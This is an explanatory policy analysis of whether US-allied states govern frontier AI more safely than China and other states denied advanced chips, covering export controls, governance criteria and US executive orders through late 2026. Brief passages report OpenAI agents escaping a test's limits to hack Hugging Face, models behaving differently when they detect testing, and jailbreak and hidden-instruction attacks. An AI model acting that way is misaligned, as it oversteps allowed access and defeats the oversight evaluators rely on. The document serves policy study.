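# Do allied states govern frontier AI more safely than the states cut off from advanced chips?

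## The claim and the groups of states it compares

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Supporters defend the chip controls on military, economic and safety grounds. On safety, they argue that the United States and its allies govern powerful AI more carefully than China does, so the world is safer while the chips stay with them. This argument depends heavily on the comparison between the two sides, which supporters often assume is correct.

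Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The danger considered here is catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. This harm could come from misuse, for example if a model helped someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Much AI policy concerns other issues, such as censorship, privacy or jobs, and a state can be strict about all of those while doing little about catastrophic risk.

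### Why chips matter

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Training a model and running it for users both require computing power, or compute. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this work, so developers use chips that perform enormous numbers of calculations at once. Only a few companies can make these chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

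Chips are easier for a government to control than model weights or research ideas, because chips have to be physically shipped and information is easy to copy.

Estimates of the American advantage vary with what they count. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much total compute as China, equivalent to one or two years of progress. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. All of these figures come from people who favour the export controls. Still, few dispute that the United States has more compute, and executives at Chinese AI companies have themselves complained of a chip shortage.

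### Who may buy the chips at the end of 2026

US policy on chip exports has changed several times since the start of 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits, but it let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, has reviewed such sales case by case. The H200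 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the ban on selling China the most advanced chips still stands.

A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was restricting imports too. It requires its own import licences and, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), wants each company to keep most of the chips Washington allows it outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in a single quarter. Several large internet companies had each received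 about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not explain why. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the chip dispute, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

On the same day, a new American rule closed, or at least narrowed, the largest legal gap in the controls. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that nobody could lawfully ship to Shanghai. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter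 now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

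Chinese developers are short of compute but not entirely cut off from it, and some chips appear to reach them through smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under questioning in Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up there.

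The rules create three groups of states relevant here. Allied states are the United States and partners with largely open access to advanced chips, chiefly the EU states and the United Kingdom, where an ordinary local company needs no licence to buy them. Recipient states get the chips under licence or by special agreement with Washington; the relevant ones are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Excluded states are those the controls bar from the most advanced chips. More than twenty countries are embargoed, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Of the excluded states, only China has developers near the frontier.

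### The safety case, step by step

The argument from safety has three steps:

1. Compute decides who reaches the frontier of AI.
2. Allied states govern frontier AI more safely than excluded states do.
3. Keeping compute among allied states therefore lowers catastrophic risk.

The following sections test the claim about governance in step 2. The other two steps can also be challenged.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a lasting chokepoint, arguing that smuggling is widespread and that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms as well as more hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors could. Defenders of the controls answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments that require compute. Both points seem partly right, since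 the controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. How much a delay improves safety depends on what people do with the extra time.

 Each side, in plainer words, is partly right.

Allied states could govern frontier AI more safely than the states cut off from advanced chips and still not lower the risk, because compute in allied hands also produces more powerful models sooner. To lower the risk, allied governance would have to be good enough for the models that the extra compute makes possible.

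### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the fullest recent statement of the case, an essay called *2028*, on 14 May 2026. In the better of the essay's two futures, Washington tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the worse one, China catches up through smuggled or rented chips and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The essay makes three different arguments, which need different evidence.

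One argument is about who sets the rules. Anthropic holds that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the norms for its use, and that elected governments should have this responsibility. The evidence is that the Chinese state already uses AI for censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang and hacking abroad. This is a serious argument about power and repression, but it bears on catastrophic risk only partly, mainly through hostile use by the state. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese state would have had first access to it. A reader in Beijing could make the same argument about an American company and the US government.

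Another is about the safety practices of Chinese developers and bears directly on step 2. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for CBRN risks. The count covers only published results, so some companies may have run tests without disclosing them. Anthropic also cites tests in which Chinese models were more often jailbroken, meaning that inputs got them to do what their safeguards should make them refuse. Some of these tests were run by the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). Anthropic also objects that Chinese developers often release capable models as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards.

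The remaining argument is about the race between American and Chinese developers. If they are nearly level, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This would hold even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones, so the argument does not depend on step 2. It does assume that the leader would use its lead to be more cautious. In the better future Anthropic describes, several American companies still share the frontier, and the essay does not explain why they would stop racing each other. Critics add that deliberately keeping China behind gives it less reason to agree to common limits.

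Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument. It asks Washington to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. In the 2028 scenario it prefers, Chinese companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's beliefs to religious dogma, held with no willingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic may still be right, and readers can check much of the evidence it cites, but the company chose which evidence to present.

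### The opposite view

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, reverse the comparison, arguing that China already regulates AI while the United States mostly debates it. Every AI service open to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The federal review that the White House set up in June 2026 was voluntary. They also argue that a country developing AI as fast as it could would let its companies buy the H200, which outperforms the domestic chips available to them, but Beijing has been reluctant to do so.

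That last inference is weak, since they explain the reluctance as a way of steering demand to Chinese chipmakers. The point about the filings is stronger, though it leaves open what the assessors look for. Graylin and Rosenwasser grade the three powers on seven kinds of policy, including data-centre energy, employment and the welfare state, and a country could get full marks on those three without having a plan for a model that helps build a pathogen.

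### Two questions, and some untidy groups

The two essays hardly contradict each other, because Anthropic's evidence on safety practice is mostly about companies and Graylin and Rosenwasser's is mostly about the state. The claim that allied states "govern AI more safely" combines two questions, whether those states govern better and whether their companies behave better.

A state's rules and its developers' safety practices can differ. A developer may publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, in a country whose law doesn't require one. It may also test a model for dangerous capabilities before release (pre-deployment testing), or invite the state or a third party to do so, and then drop the practice the following year. The difference matters for chip policy in particular, because export controls sort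 buyers mainly by country. If the gap in safety comes from the habits of a few companies, the country is only a proxy for those habits and stops being a reliable one when they change.

The groups are rough. "Allied" covers both the European Union, which has binding rules and few frontier developers, and the United States, which has most of the frontier developers and much less federal law. Graylin and Rosenwasser call Europe's frontier companies "barely existent" and blame over-regulation and a shortage of venture capital. European law on frontier models therefore applies largely to companies based elsewhere, and it would be a mistake to treat the allied states as a single government with both European rules and American developers.

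The Gulf states fit neither side of the comparison. They host American chips on terms agreed with the US government, but K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, builds on Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba. Singapore is also hard to classify. Its national model builds on Qwen, and since November 2026 the country has faced the same licence requirement as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The US government justifies that requirement by the risk of diversion, not by how those countries govern AI.

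## Which measures of governance matter for catastrophic risk

Much AI policy has little bearing on catastrophic risk, so a fair comparison of states needs measures that are relevant to it. To prevent someone from using a model to design a pathogen, for example, somebody has to find out that the model can help, somebody needs the authority to withhold it, and the developer has to protect the weights from theft.

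Eight criteria cover what a state would need, and each guards against a particular failure.

| Criterion | Question about the state | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Do its rules address CBRN misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, or only content? | Officials check what a model says about politics and never look at what it could help someone build |
| Legal force | Does the law bind developers, or do they take part by choice? | A developer drops a promise once it becomes expensive |
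| Sight before release | Can the state get access to a model and test it before the public does? | The state learns of a dangerous ability when someone misuses it |
| Stopping power | Can an official delay, restrict or withdraw a model? | Testers find a danger and nobody can act on it |
| Independent testers | Do the testers answer to someone other than the developer? | A company with a launch date marks its own work |
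| Security of weights | Must developers protect the weights, even against foreign states? | A thief runs the model without its safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Must developers report serious failures, and how fast? | The same failure happens again at another company |
| Durability | Would the arrangement outlast the present government? | A new government scraps it shortly before a dangerous model arrives |

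British MPs have drawn up a similar list of what the UK lacks. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, incident reporting and the power to halt a release. The committee also wants controls on models that companies use only in-house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that leading developers have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Loss of control could begin with one of these internal systems, so checks that start at release come late.

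### Counting laws and measuring censorship

Legislators agree fairly well on which dangers count as catastrophic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. The current bills set a high threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers wider harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, but covering these doesn't add protection against dangers such as a pathogen.

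Counting a state's AI laws doesn't show how well they address catastrophic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal provisions by the risk they address, and its long list includes CBRN and loss of control alongside consumer rights, data privacy and workers' rights. A state could pass dozens of provisions that address neither CBRN nor loss of control, and a single clause letting a regulator block the release of a dangerous model might do more to reduce catastrophic risk than all of them.

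Countries also tend to write rules before they can carry them out. A team drawn largely from Chinese institutions rated 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), using public information up to the end of August. More than half the countries had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% had reached that standard in adversarial testing and safety audits, about a quarter in incident reporting, and only about a fifth in controlling the deployment of risky systems. The team warns against reading its results as a ranking, but the figures suggest that counting laws would make most countries' governance look stronger than it is.

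Strict speech rules are also a misleading measure, because a censor and a biosecurity tester look for different things. A model can refuse every politically awkward question and still explain how to make a virus spread more easily. Speech rules are still some evidence that a state could shut down a dangerous model. A state that requires registration knows which models exist, and a regulator that can take a chatbot offline over a political remark can presumably do so over a biological one. But the rules don't show that anyone tests for biological dangers, and rules for public services don't cover a model that hasn't been released.

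### Testing a model and being able to stop it

A state can have good testers but no power to act on what they find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new institutions, with testing and the power to act on the results introduced in separate stages. At first, companies would only share their own test results with the state, and independent bodies would gradually take over the testing. A regulator could eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model, and could require further tests, more safeguards or more training if the results were poor.

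Neither the United States nor China has built such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority, which is held by people without those skills. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government, but it is not a licensing body, and developers work with it voluntarily. China has many agencies with a stake in AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk. The British committee has the same complaint about the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies don't have to show it a model before release, and nothing guarantees that they will act if its assessment differs from theirs.

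Legal power over a model may also cover only some of the stages between its development and its use. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces control over frontier AI across borders, from the model through the compute and the application to its deployment, and finds that no organisation controls every stage. A government might be able to block a chatbot for its own citizens but have no power over the foreign company that trained it. If the model is open-weight, most of the power to stop it is gone on the day it is released.

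Testing involves a trade-off between independence and access. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, often misses bugs when it has limited access or resources. An outsider with only a public chat window may learn less than the developer's own staff. The best arrangement gives full access to people who don't answer to the developer, but few legislators have insisted on it. According to CSIS, California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluation but dropped it from their bills. Government testers have their own interests too. Asia Society notes that CAISI's work ties it to "sometimes politicized" American assessments of Chinese models.

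### Theft, incidents and changes of government

The theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as an open-weight release, except that the developer did not choose it and had no chance to prepare the model for it. The thief can remove the safeguards and has no reputation to protect. The research institute RAND grades defences in security levels, based on how capable an attacker they could withstand. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If a state keeps chips from a rival but the rival steals the finished weights, the rival still gets much of what the chips produced.

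Incident reporting is meant to help companies learn from one another's failures. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the British AI minister, committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. New York's law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's law and the EU's code set deadlines that depend on severity.

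The durability of governance measures is easy to overlook because it becomes visible only when power changes hands. The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society mainly blames the decision to staff it with diplomats and security officials rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. Statutes usually last longer than executive orders or voluntary agreements because a legislature has to repeal them. In a one-party state, the danger is that leaders change their minds, which may happen less often than an election but with little to slow the change.

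### Rules on paper and rules in use

A state's score on any of these criteria could describe its written rules or what its officials do with them, and practice can be weaker or stronger than the rules suggest. A regulator may have the power to fine a developer but no staff who understand the model. No federal AI statute gave the US government the power to stop a release, but in June 2026 it used export control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, so a review of AI legislation alone would have missed the strongest tool it had.

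Enforcement records help, but they are ambiguous. If a regulator has never stopped a model, perhaps no model needed to be stopped, or companies fixed problems early because they feared an order, or the regulator wasn't paying attention. It is more useful to know what officials tested, what they found, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison. Parliaments, courts and journalists expose failures in most allied states, while Chinese institutions publish much less. China could be doing more testing, or having more accidents, than outsiders know. The World Internet Conference's ratings rely on public information, so they can't show either.

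The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers rather than states, so a developer's high grade may have nothing to do with its country's laws. The index is still useful for estimating today's risk.

### Whether safeguards and safety frameworks work

A state could do well on all eight criteria and still not be much safer if the safeguards it requires don't work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of these documents "uncertain" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest review of this question. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply, there is no standard external audit, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly. Most frameworks also lack explicit numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio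 and colleagues think it is too early to judge how new laws, including California's and the EU's, affect actual risk.

There is some evidence that frameworks change developers' behaviour. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their danger thresholds, and they added safeguards before releasing it. This is how a framework should work, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were strong enough.

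Technical safeguards started out weak but have improved. One project collected more than 60,000 attacks that got leading models to break their makers' rules. Developers' own figures show that attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads succeed less often than they used to, but the success rate within ten attempts is still relatively high. Companies respond by combining several imperfect defences, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. For open-weight models, removing dangerous material from the training data can work far better than adding defences afterwards.

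Passing a pre-release test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, in the United States as much as in China. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently then, and good results on standard tests do not reliably predict what happens in real use.

The review covers evidence only up to December 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a scientific panel supported by the United Nations was more pessimistic by September 2026. The criteria are still useful, because testing a dangerous model and having the power to stop it are close to necessary for controlling it. But nobody can yet say how much each extra point on any scale reduces the chance of disaster.

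### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose someone scores two invented states, neither based on a real country, from 0 to 3 on four of the criteria.

| | Testing | Stopping power | Security | Disclosure | Equal weights | Stopping power × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| State B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |

State A tests its models well and publishes a great deal, but it has almost no power to stop them. State B knows little about its models but can shut them down overnight. If all measures have equal weight, A scores 9 and B scores 6. If the power to stop models counts four times as much as each of the other measures, B scores 15 and A scores 12. The two states tie when it counts two and a half times as much.

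How much weight each measure deserves depends on which disasters seem likely, and facts about either state can't settle that. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, notes that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Someone who worries most about a model escaping control will care about whether it can be shut down, while someone who worries about criminals stealing a model will look at security first.

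Adding the scores is questionable because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Testing and the power to act help only in combination, since somebody has to know when to act and be able to do so. Multiplying the two scores captures this better, and gives both states a 3. A single ranking hides these choices, so comparing states on each criterion is more informative.

### Safer models and more of them

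Even a perfect scoring system would measure only how well a state handles each model, but catastrophic risk also depends on how many dangerous models there are.

In another invented example, one state has ten dangerous models, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and a second state has two, each with a 5% chance. If one model's failure doesn't affect the chance that others fail, the chance that all ten of the first state's models stay safe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one disaster. For the second state, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The first state is therefore nearly twice as likely to have a disaster, even though it is more careful with each model.

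The result depends heavily on whether models fail independently. Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share weaknesses. In the extreme case, where all the models in a state fail together or not at all, the total is 2% for the first state and 5% for the second, which reverses their order. Real models probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

The number of models matters in this comparison because the United States builds more of them than China. The United States accounted for about 65% of the world's notable AI models in 2024 and China for about 24%, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. Not all notable models are dangerous, so these shares can't be used directly to calculate total risk. But even if the United States governed each model better, that would not by itself show that American AI carries less risk in total.

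### What happens when a state is denied chips

The chip argument holds if a catastrophe anywhere in the world is less likely when a state such as China can't buy advanced chips than when it can. That depends on allied developers as well as on the excluded state.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the ten models at 2% belong to allied developers and the two at 5% to an excluded state. If the risks are again independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. If losing access to chips means the excluded state builds only one of its two models, and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 22%. But allied developers may take over the customers and the chips, and if they build three more models at 2% each, the risk rises to about 27%. If they instead use their lead to test for longer, and that halves the danger of each of their original ten models, the risk falls to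 about 14%. In this example, what allied developers do with their advantage affects the risk more than the excluded state building one fewer model.

Developers in the excluded state may respond by getting more out of older chips, buying smuggled ones or trying to steal model weights. With little compute to spare, they may also run fewer safety tests. Their government may become less willing to slow AI development. Bengio and colleagues note that countries face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could delay it, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

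The value of export controls also depends on what is already available. Researchers who study open-weight releases use the idea of marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same reasoning, preventing the development of a Chinese model achieves little if criminals could do the same damage with a model they have already downloaded, but a good deal if the Chinese model would have been the first to make some attack possible. The researchers add that small increases in marginal risk can build up over time, so a series of modest delays might be worth more than the effect of any single delay would suggest.

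Only one of the two futures will happen, so the difference between them is hard to measure. Estimates have to rely on evidence about how allied developers use a lead and how excluded developers respond to a chip shortage.

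## United States: federal policy after the repeal of Executive Order 14110

For about a year, American developers had to tell the federal government about their most powerful models. President Biden imposed this requirement through Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, and President Trump ended it on 20 January 2025. Since then the government has relied mainly on developers' cooperation, although by late 2026 it was asking them for much more than in 2025.

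An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can rely on powers that Congress has granted, but it can't create new ones, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order.

### What Biden's order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make demands on industry for national defence. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even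 if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software tools, or copy itself.

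The order's interim thresholds required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre also had to report it and its location. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. At 40% of full speed, it would need about a month. The government would thus have learned from the cluster reports where someone could train such a model within weeks.

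Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. It is also crude, because developers can get the same abilities from less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models that matter. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

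The government had a legal right to information about unreleased models and the protection of their weights, even though developers did not have to pass a test, meet a safety standard or wait for approval. A company that had done little testing had few results to report.

The order also required agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The reporting proposal was an early attempt to deal with rented compute, which Washington approached through export licences in November 2026.

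### What the repeal ended and what survived

Trump's repeal ended the duty to report. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to restore the duty without a new law.

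The clearest loss from the repeal was the early warning that companies' reports gave the government. It is hard to tell how much safety the country lost overall, because the government never published those reports and the order gave it no power to stop a model if a report was alarming.

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with that aim, and write a plan. The plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. According to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), its three pillars were faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The accompanying executive orders aimed to promote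 exports of American AI, speed up permits for data centres and keep "biased" AI out of federal procurement.

The plan contained some measures against catastrophic risk. It called on federal officials to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, and it kept the idea of requiring federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. But it put no new safety duties on developers.

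The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST to test models and write guidance, was the main institution to survive the repeal. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to new models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI continued much of the same technical work and remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, but with a narrower focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

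### The order of June 2026, step by step

The administration returned to frontier models in the spring of 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. One change cut the time the government would have with a model to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14.

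The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
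2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

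The process is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a bank or utility that gets it before criminals do can look for and fix weaknesses in its own systems. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate patches. This is a sensible response to a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders. It would do less about a model that helped design a pathogen, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as fast as a software patch.

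Such a model might not even enter the process, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology or good at deceiving its overseers, but mediocre at hacking, would not be covered. Biden's definition included all of these dangers. CAISI could still test for them by agreement with a developer, but its parent department, Commerce, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult in the June process.

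The order also sets out no step for a model that turns out to be too dangerous. It doesn't provide for an extension of the 30 days or require the developer to fix what the testers find. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

This clause only stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on that section of the order. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The government used one of those powers, export control, to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the same month. Developers therefore had reason to wonder what might happen if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

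Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, policy advocates urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The order required classification only for the benchmarking. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass it. That case doesn't extend to the rules of procedure, and without them outsiders can't tell what developers agreed to, how officials choose the trusted partners or what happens after a bad result.

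### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that its models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor also assesses the controls. Fourth,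 an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

As written, this goes well beyond the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats, and its attention to alignment is relevant to loss of control. It also applies during training, so it includes powerful models that companies use internally before release. Biden's order asked companies to report on such models but did not ask for an outside audit.

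The accord's weakness is that it creates no legal requirements, though according to its text, codifying the measures might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The first deadlines were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Elon Musk signed in September.

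These dates make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, such as having an auditor on 1 January. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, who will start work before the company's own minimum standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether those procedures would stop a dangerous model. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

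### Who does the government's testing

If the companies' own auditors are too lenient, the natural check on them is CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is poorly equipped for that role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its annual budget as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

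In the same report, two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

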